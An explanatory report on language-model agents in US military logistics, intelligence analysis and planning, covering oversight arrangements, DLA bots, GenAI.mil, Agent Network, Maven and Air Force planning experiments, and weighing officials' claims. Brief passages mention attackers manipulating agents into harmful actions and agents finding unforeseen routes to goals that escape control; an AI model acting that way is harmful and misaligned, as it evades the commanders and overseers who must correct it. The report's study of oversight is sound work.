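# AI agents for multi-step military work in logistics and analysis: reliability and human oversight

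## What is an AI agent, and what military work is it given?

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it chooses and carries out successive steps towards a goal. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to respond to text with text. A tool is any function the agent can call, such as a database query, a file edit or a message. Armed forces have begun to give agents staff work that many people used to handle, such as finding shortages, drafting orders, combining intelligence reports and preparing options for commanders. Little of this work involves controlling weapons directly, but the people who command weapons, convoys and budgets act on the results. How far they can rely on an agent depends on how often it completes long tasks correctly and whether people notice its failures in time.

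Anthropic (2026), a company that develops language models and sells agents built on them, told the US government in March that the term "agent" has no rigorous, settled definition yet. In 2025, the programmer Simon Willison decided to interpret engineers' use of the term as meaning a language model that uses tools in a bounded loop to achieve goals. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards institute, similarly describes an agent as at least one generative model plus software that gives it tools and some discretion over their use. The notice covers only systems whose actions affect "external state", meaning persistent changes outside the agent system itself, so it includes an agent that can alter a stock record.

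### The parts and the loop

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) assembles a generic architecture from the technical and policy literature. The paper offers it as an illustration and does not claim that any fielded system looks like this, but the architecture is adequate for naming an agent's parts.

A person uses the operator interface to set the goal, see the results and override the agent. The model interprets the request and picks the next action. The control loop is ordinary software that sends text to the model, executes the action the model picks, and returns the result. Tools connect the loop to databases, sensors and other systems. Memory includes both the working text of the current session and persistent memory, which the agent keeps between sessions, so an officer coming on watch inherits what the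 agent gathered for the previous one. Subagents are other agents to which the first agent hands part of the task. Willison left the words "set by a user" out of his definition because a subagent's goal may come from another model.

Suppose a supply sergeant asks why a part ordered six weeks ago has not arrived. The control loop passes the question to the model along with a description of each available tool. The model writes a short piece of structured text that names a tool and its inputs, here an order-status query with the part number. The control loop, not the model, runs the query on the supply database. It appends the result to the text, and the model reads the whole text again. Perhaps the database lists the part as on order, but under a document number from 2017. The model might next request a search for any newer order, and then a check of the stock on the unit's own shelves. The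 loop ends when the model writes a reply to the sergeant instead of another tool call.

The sergeant is fictional, but Army units have had this problem with document numbers. *Using GCSS-Army to Address the Challenge of Long Lead Time Parts*, a U.S. Army article about its logistics software, describes how units found current orders tied to document numbers from 2015 or 2017 and had to track down and clear them.

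The loop can also stop early. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers first published in December 2024, describes agents that pause for a person at checkpoints or when they get stuck, and notes that developers often cap the number of rounds. The guide also warns that errors can compound. Each result becomes part of the next input, so if the model misreads a stock figure in the third round, it works from the wrong figure in the fourth. For this reason, Richard and colleagues treat the trajectory, the whole sequence of steps, tool calls and intermediate results in one run, as the unit of an agent's behaviour. An agent can reach a correct final answer through a bad trajectory, and a similar trajectory may produce a wrong answer in the next run.

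### Chatbots and scripted bots

A chatbot answers questions and leaves any action to a person. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes one that the US Army calls Staff Sgt. Star. Recruiters ask it which waiver an applicant needs, and it answers from a curated set of approved guidance. The recruiter then does the paperwork, so a person can catch a wrong answer before it enters the record. According to Anthropic, an attacker who manipulates a chatbot gets it to give a bad answer, while one who manipulates an agent gets it to take a bad action.

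A scripted bot acts, but it repeats a fixed sequence of steps and doesn't use a language model to make choices. The Defense Logistics Agency (DLA), which supplies the US armed forces, has used such bots for years. *The bots are coming* (Moore, 2018), an article on the agency's site, described them as a way to automate structured, repetitive processes with established rules, such as data entry or password resets. The method has not changed much. According to *Bot boost* (Skelton, 2026), a DLA team first maps a process with the employees who carry it out, then builds the bot and tests it under many conditions. The bots route referrals, notify suppliers and retrieve proof of delivery. One of the team's analysts said a process has to be well defined and consistently followed before it can be automated.

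That requirement limits scripted bots, but it also makes them easier to check, because testers can compare a bot's behavior with the map. When a case isn't on the map, the bot halts or makes the same mistake every time, and a repeated mistake is comparatively easy to find. Developers use an agent when nobody can draw the map in advance.

In a middle case, a developer puts a language model inside a fixed sequence, for instance to turn a mechanic's free-text fault report into a part number, while ordinary code handles everything before and after. Anthropic calls this a workflow and keeps "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own process, though it acknowledges that some of its customers use "agent" for both. Military announcements also use the term loosely. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* (the department is the former Department of Defense) offers staff "custom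 AI assistants" in one sentence and "custom agents" in the next. Konkel (2026), in *‘Digital employees’ are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency*, reports nearly 200 "agentic-AI bots" already running there, but it is unclear from that phrase how many choose their own steps. Such a count means little without knowing whether a model picks the next step and what it has permission to change.

*The Controllability Trap* (2026), a proposal for governing military agents, lists abilities that older automation lacked: interpreting goals in ordinary language, making plans of many steps, calling tools, and coordinating with other agents. It argues that each ability creates a way of losing control that has no counterpart in traditional military automation. That is probably slightly overstated, since a scripted bot with write access can also spoil ten thousand records within hours. But an agent, unlike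 a scripted bot, can find a route to its goal that nobody had thought of, and such routes are hard to forbid in advance because they are hard to foresee.

### Three kinds of work

Logistics and administration are the least dramatic kind of work. Agents track stock, forecast demand, draft orders and write reports. The launch text for Agent Designer mentions after-action reports and financial data. Richard and colleagues go further in one scenario, where an agent monitors unit readiness across a theatre, queries logistics feeds unprompted and proposes new assignments. A wrong output can send a part to the wrong base, leave a truck off the road or commit money needed elsewhere. People can usually correct these mistakes with some time and annoyance, but not always. In MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026), the DLA's chief information officer says that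 some weapon-system parts take two to five years to procure, produce and deliver. If a forecast misses a shortage of one of these parts, reordering won't fix it quickly.

The second kind of work is analyzing large amounts of data, such as intelligence reports, sensor feeds, intercepted signals and maintenance records. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), written for the Brazilian armed forces, proposes an agent that would correlate radar detections, signal intercepts and intelligence reports to estimate how likely and how severe a threat is, and show the operator the evidence behind the estimate. An error here gives a commander a picture that omits a real threat or includes one that does not exist. Such errors are harder to catch than a bad supply order, which comes to light when the delivery fails to arrive. The agent also chooses which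 sources to query, so it influences what evidence a person checking its work would review.

Accurate analysis can also do harm. MeriTalk quotes Garrett Lee of the software company Broadcom, who imagines an AI system with access to maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness and deployment information, each properly protected. If someone asked which units will struggle over the next 60 days, the answer would be an assessment of vulnerabilities that no single document contained. The case is hypothetical and Lee's division sells security products, but the scenario requires nothing unusual.

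The third kind of work is preparing plans. A military staff presents candidate plans, or courses of action, to a commander, who picks one or asks the staff to try again. In another scenario from Richard and colleagues, an agent receives a campaign objective, assigns parts of it to separate subagents for sustainment, strikes and intelligence collection, then merges their results. It keeps its planning history, so earlier options influence later ones. People can die if the commander adopts a bad plan, such as one that assumes fuel that is not there. The agent may also discard the best option early, in which case the commander never learns that it existed.

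Planning is also the staff work closest to the use of force. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, reports on a tool intended to suggest targets. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) argues that some language-model agents have no place in the sequence that runs from finding a target to striking it, because the initiative and interpretation that make them attractive also displace the judgment of the people involved. It allows that other military uses of agents may be compatible with human control. It is harder to say which uses those are, since a list of options already reflects a good deal of judgment about what to leave out.

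### In the loop and on the loop

A person is in the loop when the agent needs their approval for each action before it takes effect. A person is on the loop when the agent acts without waiting for approval, while the person watches and can stop it. The two differ most when the person is busy, asleep or confused, because an agent that needs approval will wait (unless the person has started approving without reading), while an agent that is only being watched will go ahead.

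One system can mix the two. The Brazilian proposal requires a person to approve any recommendation that would affect operational or weapon systems, which puts a person in the loop for those actions. Anthropic argues against approval of every step, saying that it removes much of the efficiency and that the person might as well do the task directly. It proposes that people set the direction, review outputs and intervene when something goes wrong. The company has an obvious commercial interest in that conclusion, but its point about efficiency is hard to dispute for longer tasks.

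Neither arrangement guarantees that the person understands what is going on. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that developers mostly measure agents by speed, accuracy and throughput and treat oversight as a separate matter, even though just following what an agent is doing is difficult. For a person on the loop, the power to stop an agent is also useful only if the stop comes before the damage or if someone can reverse the damage afterwards.

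### An invented example: parts for trucks

The following example and its numbers are invented. A supply officer asks an agent which of a battalion's trucks will lack a part within 30 days, and what to do about it. The agent finds the shortages, checks stock at three depots, compares delivery times and drafts transfer orders. This takes 40 steps, counting each tool call and its result as one step.

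| Steps | What the agent does | Reads or writes | Can someone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Opens the truck register, service schedule, mileage log and fault reports | Reads | Nothing to undo |
| 5–12 | Looks up the battalion's stock and open orders for eight parts and works out when each will run out | Reads | Nothing to undo |
| 13 | Saves a list of five parts that will run short, and the trucks that need them | Writes, to its own notes | Yes |
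| 14–28 | Queries each of three depots for each of the five parts | Reads | Nothing to undo |
| 29–31 | Looks up delivery times from each depot | Reads | Nothing to undo |
| 32 | Saves a comparison of the depots | Writes, to its own notes | Yes |
| 33–37 | Drafts five transfer orders in the supply system | Writes | Yes, until their release |
| 38 | Checks the drafts against the stock figures | Reads | Nothing to undo |
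| 39 | Sends the drafts and a summary to the supply officer | Writes | Only by sending a correction |
| 40 | Releases the orders that the officer approves | Writes | Not easily, once a depot ships |

In 31 of the 40 steps, the agent only reads data. In two of the nine steps where it writes, it writes only to its own notes. The other seven change external state in NIST's sense, but only the last of them starts a movement of goods.

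Supply systems let people cancel orders, so step 40 is not strictly irreversible. But an older Navy training text, *Material Obligation Validation*, warns that a confirmed cancellation may still lead to transport charges or contract termination costs. The Defense Logistics Agency's *Mass or Universal Cancellation of Requisitions* (2015) has procedures for "frustrated shipments", which are goods that a mass cancellation strands in transit. While a part is on its way to the wrong battalion, the battalion that needs it cannot use it.

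With a person in the loop at every step, the officer would give 40 approvals, 31 of them for lookups. The version in the table asks for one approval, just before step 40. With the officer on the loop, the agent would release the orders itself, and the officer could try to cancel them before a depot shipped. Existing procedure may also give people time to catch a bad order. According to the article on the Army's logistics software, units typically allowed up to two weeks for a part to pass through ordering, review and release and for a shipping date to appear. That delay would take up nearly half of the 30 days, so a battalion that wanted the benefit of a fast agent would be under some pressure to shorten it.

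The officer can miss an earlier mistake when the only approval comes before step 40. Suppose that in step 9 the agent finds a sixth part listed as on order, under one of those document numbers from 2017, and counts it as on its way. The agent then leaves the part off the list in step 13 and doesn't check it again in the remaining 27 steps. The officer receives five correct orders and approves them, and three weeks later a truck stops running because it lacks the sixth part.

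## Where do armed forces use agents for logistics and staff work, and with what results?

The Pentagon gives its whole workforce a website where people can build agents for their own jobs. Separately, organisations such as the Defense Logistics Agency and individual Army units use agents to automate their own processes. Nearly all the public figures come from officials who run or promote these programs, and they cover agents, users and hours saved far more often than mistakes.

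### GenAI.mil and Agent Designer

GenAI.mil is the Pentagon's portal to commercial language models. According to Vincent (2026), *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, the department announced it in December 2025 for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors, at first with only Google's Gemini. Early users had mixed reactions, but the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force have since made it their preferred system, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents*.

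Ordinary staff are among those building their own agents with Agent Designer, a tool the department added in March 2026. Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary of defense, told a conference that the department was giving its workforce the tool, encouraging people to use it and watching them innovate on their own.

The models on the portal have cleared Impact Level 5, which Vincent describes as the highest authorization for systems that hold sensitive but unclassified data. Staff can therefore give them nonpublic material, but not classified plans. The risk that Lee of Broadcom described remains, because unclassified records can also reveal sensitive information when combined.

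Glassman also gave the best-known figure for the portal, 100,000 agents built in about two weeks, or roughly 7,000 a day. The portal had some 1.2 million users at the time, so there was about one agent for every 12 users.

But the count includes every agent that somebody built, even if nobody uses it. The 1.2 million figure is for distinct users, so it doesn't show how many people come back. In the remarks DefenseScoop reported, Glassman didn't say how many agents are in regular use, or how many can change a record or send a message. An agent that can't do such things may just be a chatbot with saved instructions.

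Some of the 100,000 agents were probably built because managers wanted them. Glassman said that staff were "pressurized" to use the tool and that leaders were "cattle-driving" everything into GenAI.mil. He attributed this to the department's loss of "really, really good people" through a resignation program and to the added work from the war with Iran. Short-staffed offices have the most to gain from agents but fewer people to check their output.

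Glassman's main example of a result came from an office of this kind. A team owed Congress a report and had fewer people than before to write it, so he told them to use GenAI.mil and do the best they could. About a week later, they told him it was their best report in five years. He did not say which report it was. The team members were judging their own work, and they gave that judgment to the official who had told them to use the tool. They may well be right, but an assessment by the report's readers in Congress, or a count of corrections, would be much better evidence.

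Glassman doesn't expect "cold, hard metrics" for all the gains in efficiency. He compared measuring them to measuring how much people gained when they moved from typewriters to PCs and Microsoft Word. His point is reasonable for a whole department but less persuasive for a single task, because an office can time ten reports written with an agent and ten without, then have someone count the errors in each set without knowing which is which. The comparison with Word is also incomplete, because an agent can supply the facts in a report and a word processor doesn't.

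On August 31, 2026, the department added two more models, OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Starshield AI's Grok. ChatGPT Mil is for unclassified, document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. Officials said its core features were chat, files, projects and custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that a user sets up for a particular purpose), and that more would follow. A person familiar with OpenAI's work told Vincent that staff could use it for repeatable workflows such as filling out travel forms. Little of this requires a model to choose a long series of steps, so growing use of GenAI.mil is weak evidence that the use of agents is growing.

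Anthropic's Claude was also on the original list of models. The company wanted contract terms that barred using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded access for all "lawful purposes". The department then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered personnel to remove its products from national security systems. In late August a federal judge ruled the designation illegal. Even an office that only wants help with stock reports can lose the model its agent runs on for reasons unrelated to how well the model works. If the office moved the agent to another company's model, it would have to test the agent again.

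### Bots at the Defense Logistics Agency

The Defense Logistics Agency handles $55 billion to $60 billion of supply activity a year, in roughly 13 billion transactions, according to MeriTalk (2026). In September 2026, Konkel reported in MeriTalk that the agency had nearly 200 "agentic-AI bots", which its chief information officer said were already running autonomously. This is one of the larger known deployments in military logistics if all of them are language-model agents, but if most are scripted bots, the agency is mainly continuing to use a technology it has used for years.

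A system that runs autonomously isn't necessarily an AI agent, since scripted bots also run autonomously in the everyday sense. The Defense Logistics Agency says that in 2018 it became the first federal organization to develop "unattended" bots, which carry out tasks in other systems without human involvement. One of its branches, Land and Maritime, uses scripted bots to close supply discrepancy reports that are only informational.

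The size of the older fleet doesn't show what the 200 are either. ExecutiveGov reported that the agency had more than 120 bots in service in December 2021 and was adding about 40 a year. Nextgov's *Defense Logistics Agency Enlists ‘Citizen Developers’ to Grow its RPA Bot Army* (2021) described plans to double that rate. Even at 40 a year, the agency would have had around 300 scripted bots by September 2026 if it had retired none. So the 200 could be a new group that the agency counts separately, what remains of the old fleet under a new name, or older bots to which someone has added a language model for one step.

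Roberts, the Defense Logistics Agency's chief information officer, has given reasons to doubt that language models do much of the agency's core work. GovCIO Media & Research's *AI's Impact on Warfighting Starts With Logistics* reports that the agency looked at tools such as ChatGPT and decided that logistics operations needed something more accurate and more deterministic. A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input, which a language-model agent often does not. In November 2025 Roberts said that the agency had justified its spending on AI by concentrating on deterministic models, because people could have high confidence in their output (Nextgov, *AI enhances Defense Logistics Agency's end-to-end operations, CIO says*, 2025). In March 2025 the agency had said that it had more than 55 models in production, testing or use, in areas such as demand planning and supply-chain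 risk. A demand-planning model predicts how many of a part customers will order, which does not require a language model.

Roberts said, however, that the agency had already deployed AI agents in customer service and in its IT infrastructure. The customer-service agents answer the question he hears most, "Where is my order?" A help-desk employee may have to search 24 or 25 systems to find out. GovCIO Media & Research's *Agencies Use AI to Boost Efficiency, Cybersecurity Under White House Mandates* describes an earlier plan to use agentic AI to connect roughly 24 systems to chatbots for this purpose. Choosing which system to query next is substantive work for an agent, even if the customer sees only a chat window, and it is fairly safe as long as the agent only reads data.

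*DLA CIO discusses logistics, where AI potential meets reality* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that Roberts distinguished between bots and AI at a conference in February 2026. He said that automated bots could do the work of more than a dozen employees, but that AI systems were not yet completely trustworthy. He wanted AI to help people make decisions, not to make them itself. He probably still had this distinction in mind in September, so some of the 200 are probably language-model agents. But none of these accounts gives the split, and it would be rash to count all 200 as agents.

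Defense Logistics Agency employees submitted nearly 200 AI use cases after the agency's first hackathon in 2024, and the agency was exploring more than 200 in March 2025. A use case is an idea for applying AI, and many never become software that anyone runs.

### The "digital employee"

The agency plans to use AI for more than answering questions about orders. In the Defense Logistics Agency's *A conversation with the chief information officer* (March 2026), Roberts said that there "is going to be" what he would call a digital employee. He described it as an assistant for the workforce and said that AI would do nothing the agency wasn't already doing. In February he had said that the models would need training for this role and that employees would need training in how far to trust them.

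By August the agency had opened a center to speed up the change. It began work on July 15 and will close after 18 months, according to Goulait (2026) in *Agency Transformation Center to aid AI adoption, modernize operations*. Its deputy director, Sean De Lorenzo, said that agentic AI had proven its worth, but the article gives no figures to support this. He expects early gains from cutting steps in complex processes. The director, Maj. Gen. Stephanie Howard, described agents that would run in the background and flag things for staff to look at once the agency had brought its data together. Konkel's report of nearly 200 autonomous bots came out a month later. The agency may have moved very quickly, or officials may be using "agent" for different things.

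Agents might eventually replace a human check on some of the agency's contract orders. The agency handles about 10,000 automated orders a day, and its software passes any order it can't complete to a person. Roberts said in November 2025 that the next step was to keep orders automated without having to "kick out for a human to go and fix it". He did not say that language-model agents would take over these orders, but agents are an obvious candidate because these are the orders that fixed rules could not handle.

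Such orders would be hard for any agent to handle because they would include the unusual cases, such as a supplier whose details don't match or a price that looks wrong. The person who used to see those cases no longer would. Small error rates also matter at this volume. If the software wrongly completed one order in a thousand, the agency would place ten bad orders every day.

The agency has published savings for scripted bots. At its Weapons Support branch, bots completed more than 75,000 records across 20 use cases and saved about 18,000 hours of work, according to Skelton. That is equivalent to nine employees working full time for a year, at 2,000 hours each, or a little over 14 minutes a record. The time per record is believable if an employee would have had to copy information between systems. But the article doesn't explain how the hours were calculated, and it doesn't mention subtracting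 the time employees spent mapping processes and building, testing and repairing the bots.

The agency also claims that its whole bot program avoids about $40 million a year in manual labor, an estimate of what the work would have cost if people had done it. An official quoted alongside the figure said the hours go to more complicated tasks, so the agency's wage bill need not fall by $40 million. In *Pentagon's logistics agency utilizes software bots to improve accuracy, efficiency* (Molinaro, 2021), the program's manager said that the metric the team watched most closely was hours contributed back to the mission. That metric is sensible for a scripted bot that has passed its tests and repeats the same steps, but poor for an agent, because a fast agent that makes mistakes may score better than a slow one that doesn't.

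### Data that agents would have to work with

An agent that looks for shortages can only be as accurate as the stock records it reads. Roberts has said that the agency's analysts spend much of their time gathering data from separate sources, and that the data have gaps. Howard gave the example of warehouse staff, who could already see which rack and bin an item was in but had to use different systems and screens. According to MeriTalk, in October 2026 the agency was still trying to establish a single authoritative source of data and correct inconsistent practices that made information hard to share.

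When records are scattered across systems, conflicts between them cause an agent more trouble than the extra lookups. Two systems may show different stock figures for the same part. An experienced clerk may know that one of them lags by a few days after a delivery. Unless somebody has written that down where the agent will read it, the agent has to guess which figure to use, and its summary to the supply officer may not mention that the two systems disagreed.

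Officials have described two ways to fix this. In GovCIO Media & Research's account, Roberts preferred to leave data where they were, identify the authoritative source for each kind and connect those sources. Goulait's article describes a plan to pull all the agency's data into one cloud environment. Howard said the agency was "well on the way" to getting all of its own data and hoped to add data from the armed services and industry. Either approach would give an agent one answer per question, but it would not correct a stock figure that somebody typed wrongly, and systems that all draw on the same figure would have no second one to reveal the mistake.

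Roberts told the February conference not to wait for perfect data, because the agency already makes decisions on imperfect data. He is right that waiting causes problems, since a unit that needs a part this month can't wait for a clean database. But people and agents don't handle bad data equally well. The Army units that cleared orders with outdated document numbers did so because somebody noticed that the numbers looked odd. An agent might flag them too, but before relying on one, the agency would need to test it on the agency's own records with known errors added.

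The network is another weak point. Roberts mentioned the difficulty of working while disconnected, since an adversary can disable tools that depend on communications by attacking those communications. This would be serious in the Pacific, where the Marine Corps wants AI to simplify supply. Hlad (2026) reports in *Can AI help the Marines simplify sustainment in the Pacific?* that the service is testing a "logistics decision engine" at theatre level, the command level that covers a whole region. It is unclear from the name whether a language model chooses the steps, and the test is still in progress, so it can't yet be counted as a result. A wrong recommendation at that level could send scarce supplies to the wrong island, so the most useful result would be a comparison between the engine's recommendations and those of experienced planners who had the same data.

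### Time savings in Army cyber work and reporting

Capt. Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, has made two of the most specific claims about agents in staff work. According to MeriTalk, his team worked alongside soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division at Fort Campbell, Kentucky, and built an agent that cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15. The team then enlisted the cyber officers to help spread its use. His team also built a Spot Report Agent for the White House task force on the FIFA World Cup, with personnel from the FBI, the Coast Guard and the military. A spot report is a short account of a recent event. Hetrick said the agent cut the reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds.

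Working next to the users is a good way to build software, and savings this large are probably at least partly real. But Hetrick speaks for the team that built both agents, and his figures are unclear in basic ways. The 100 hours could be one person's work over several weeks or a large team's work over two days. The 15 hours could be the work people still do or the total time from start to finish. It is also unclear whether the agent skips steps that people used to take, such as phoning a witness to confirm an event.

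| Claim | Who gave it | What it compares with | Errors and checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber workflow: 100 hours to 15 | Hetrick, whose team built the agent | The earlier workflow, with no method given | Not mentioned |
| Spot reports: 20 minutes to 90 seconds | Hetrick, whose team built the agent | The earlier process, with no method given | Not mentioned |
| Report to Congress: best in five years | The team that wrote it, through Glassman | The team's own earlier reports | Not mentioned |
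| Scripted bots: 18,000 hours saved | The Defense Logistics Agency | Manual handling of the same work, with no method given | Tests before use, but no count of errors afterwards |

Checking and errors can greatly reduce such savings. The real saving per task is the old time minus the new time, the time spent checking, and the average time spent fixing any extra errors. On Hetrick's figures, the Spot Report Agent saves 18.5 minutes a report. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an officer spends four minutes checking each report, and one in 20 still goes out with a mistake that nobody would have made before. If other people spend two hours fixing each mistake, that adds an average of six minutes a report, and the saving falls to 8.5 minutes. If one report in ten has such a mistake, the saving falls to 2.5 minutes.

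On time alone, the agent would still be worth having in both cases. But the office that writes the reports would still see a saving of more than 14 minutes, because the people who receive the reports would be the ones to lose time to the mistakes. A unit that times only its own work will therefore tend to overrate its agent. But if tired people made many mistakes under the old process and the agent makes fewer, the true saving is larger than Hetrick's figure.

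MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports that the command, which runs and defends the Army's networks, began its effort in April with a handful of agent roles, such as data engineer, and has since moved on to mapping out an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents. Its commander, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, said in October that all the work still had a human in the loop. He said each machine team checks in daily with its human team, which then checks the agents' work and retrains them if needed. A daily review is a weaker safeguard than approval of each action, and it is unclear from his remarks which he meant by "in the loop". Either way, any estimate of the time agents save should account for the hours people spend checking their work.

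Eubank expects those hours to shrink. The command watches how the agents perform and decides, daily and weekly, which tasks they may do alone. Under Project Griffin, the Army is also looking for companies to build agents that would detect malicious activity on its networks and respond to it autonomously. It received more than 100 submissions and planned to announce the first two awards in mid-October.

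## Where do agents analyse intelligence and prepare plans, and with what results?

MeriTalk reports that one of the first jobs Army Cyber Command gave its agents was exploitation analyst, someone who looks for ways into an adversary's network and for information worth collecting there. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched a much larger project, Agent Network, in which it wants agents to read intelligence and present options to commanders around the world. Officials explained the agents' purpose when they announced the project but gave no figures on how well the agents work. The best figures on machine-made plans come from US Air Force experiments in Las Vegas, where language models were only one part of the software.

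### Agent Network

According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, Agent Network's AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for a commander "within seconds". MeriTalk reports that the project launched on June 25 and that its first uses are military decision-making and predictive targeting, which presumably means forecasting where targets will appear. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) leads the project with the US commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. The contractors include Palantir, which builds much of the Pentagon's targeting software, and Lumbra, whose software coordinates agents.

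The department said that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders stay in charge of every decision. The agents still have a lot of influence, because commanders never see the targets that the agents rank too low to show. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) describes the project as covering everything from campaign planning to carrying out the kill chain that ends in a strike. MeriTalk's account also has people in "supervisory roles", which is looser oversight than approving each step.

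The targeting agents probably did not exist on launch day. CDAO's website describes a phased approach that starts with a framework for agents and puts the first targeting agents in use "within the first year". If that year began in June 2026, they could arrive as late as June 2027. Although the launch statement is in the present tense and quotes CDAO head Cameron Stanley calling the project "warfighting AI at operational scale", the June launch was probably the start of the work, and 2026 is too early to look for results.

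Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* includes some doubts about agentic AI, one of them from Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP. He argues that today's language models do about the same amount of computing for each word or piece of a word, whether the task is easy or hard, so they can't reliably complete tasks that need more. This limits a model that works alone, but it matters less for an agent, which can hand a refuelling schedule to an ordinary optimisation program, provided that it picks the right program and reads the answer correctly.

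Illia Pashkov, who founded SINT Labs and edits a publication about agents, told Defense One that he had watched agents do weeks of analyst work in an afternoon. He didn't name the task or say how many errors the agents made. A defence intelligence official outside the project was enthusiastic about letting people build their own agents, but said that tracking how each one performs is a major challenge and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible. If the official is right, the department may struggle to report results for Agent Network even after years of operation.

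### Thunderforge

Agent Network resembles an earlier program called Thunderforge. Drinkall (2025) reports in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* that the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, awarded the contract in March 2025 to a team that included Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft. The team was to build a prototype in which language-model agents read large volumes of operational data and draft plans and orders. The software would then wargame each course of action by playing it out against a simulated opponent before the staff relied on it. The Indo-Pacific and European commands were to get it first, and the other regional commands later.

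Agent Network involves the same two commands as Thunderforge and also prepares options for commanders. It may be Thunderforge's successor, but this is an inference, as the department's launch statement doesn't mention Thunderforge and names different companies. The two projects also differ in emphasis. Thunderforge was for planning across a whole theatre, which staffs do over days or weeks, with time to test plans in simulation. Agent Network adds targeting, where the advertised pace is seconds and there is less time for such testing.

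Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told a House subcommittee in May that CDAO and European Command were also developing an "Agentic Warfighting" initiative for decision-making and process automation, and that Indo-Pacific Command was working on a Joint Sustainment Decision Tool for supply and risk. Stanley gave no results for either, and his description suggests the second may not involve agents.

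### The Maven Smart System and the war with Iran

Project Maven began in 2017 with the narrow job of flagging objects of interest in drone video. Intelligence analysts were spending sixteen-hour days watching this video for small anomalies, and the project's engineers built image-recognition models to help them. These models label what is in a picture, but they don't read reports or choose what to do next.

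The Maven Smart System, which runs on Palantir's software and has more than 50,000 users, grew out of that project. Stanley says this was because good image recognition was of little use to analysts who had to switch between eight disconnected screens. The system now gives commanders and their staffs one shared view of the battlefield, drawing on sources such as intercepted signals and commercial data. Much of what users see therefore comes from databases and mapping software, and image recognition supplies some of the objects on the map.

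It is harder to establish what language models do in Maven. In a list of US military contracts, Drinkall marks their use there only as "inferred". He is more definite about Anthropic's Claude, which has been available for classified work through Amazon's and Palantir's systems since November 2024, with summarising intelligence among its uses. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, citing MIT Technology Review, adds that the military has used commercial models on classified networks to analyse targets in Iran. According to the article, those models only answer questions and don't learn from the classified data. This distinguishes answering from training, so it doesn't rule out that some of the models also chose their own steps. There is fair evidence that language models helped with targeting in 2026, but these accounts contain none that agents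 did.

Stanley testified on May 14, 2026 that the Maven Smart System and the War Data Platform, a shared store of military data, had "enabled U.S. forces to strike upwards of 13,000 targets" during Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran. Some reports put the time at 38 days, but Stanley's written statement gives only the number of targets and "just weeks". He was describing work since February, so the average must have been at least 120 targets a day, even if the strikes were spread over the whole period up to the hearing.

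The word "enabled" is broad enough to cover every strike in a campaign where all headquarters use the same shared map, including strikes on targets that people found and planned for in the ordinary way. Stanley credited no strike to an agent or a language model, and he gave no count of strikes on wrong targets. It is also unclear what became faster. He said in one passage that targeting timelines had gone "from days into seconds", and in another that the time needed to synchronise targeting in the region had gone from weeks to hours. These could be two different steps, but he defined neither. He also runs the office responsible for both systems, and he told Congress that the remaining question was how to extend them to three million users.

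### The DASH experiments

The Air Force has published much more about its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each experiment, teams of software developers watch military crews at work, quickly build a tool for one part of the job, and then compare how crews perform with and without it. The Air Force reported that in the first experiment, in the summer of 2025, AI made planning seven times faster, with no more mistakes than people made.

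| Experiment | Task | Speed | Usable plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, 2025 | Choose the best weapon for an identified target | Ten options in about 8 seconds, against three in 16 minutes for people | "On par" with people; 70% in one case |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Write courses of action across air, sea, space and cyber | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes for people | 97% for the best tool, 48% for people |
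| MASH, May 2026 | Recommend actions against a target, choose weapons, write courses of action | Five or six tasks in the time of one, on one officer's estimate | Not given |
| DASH, July 2026 | Recommend actions against a target, write courses of action | Not given | Not given |

Accounts of the second experiment seem to conflict. Henley reports in an official article, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, that the software was about as accurate as people, and that in one case a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, who worked on the Air Force's battle management program, was less positive. He told reporters that the machine-made plans "weren't necessarily completely viable", according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than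 humans can* (2025). Both accounts can be true if people's plans also contained many errors, since software could then match people and still produce many plans that wouldn't work.

The general said the errors were subtle, along the lines of choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. Such an error is harder to catch than a plan that sends tanks on an air mission, because only someone who knows sensors would notice it, and that person may not be on shift.

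The speedup reported for DASH 2 depends on how it is calculated. Breaking Defense compared the number of plans produced per unit of time and got a 400-fold advantage for the machines. The wait for a set of options fell by a factor of 120, from 16 minutes to 8 seconds. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) reports that Col. John Ohlund, who leads the program, described a 16-fold gain. None of these figures includes the time a person needs to check a plan before using it, which a commander would care about.

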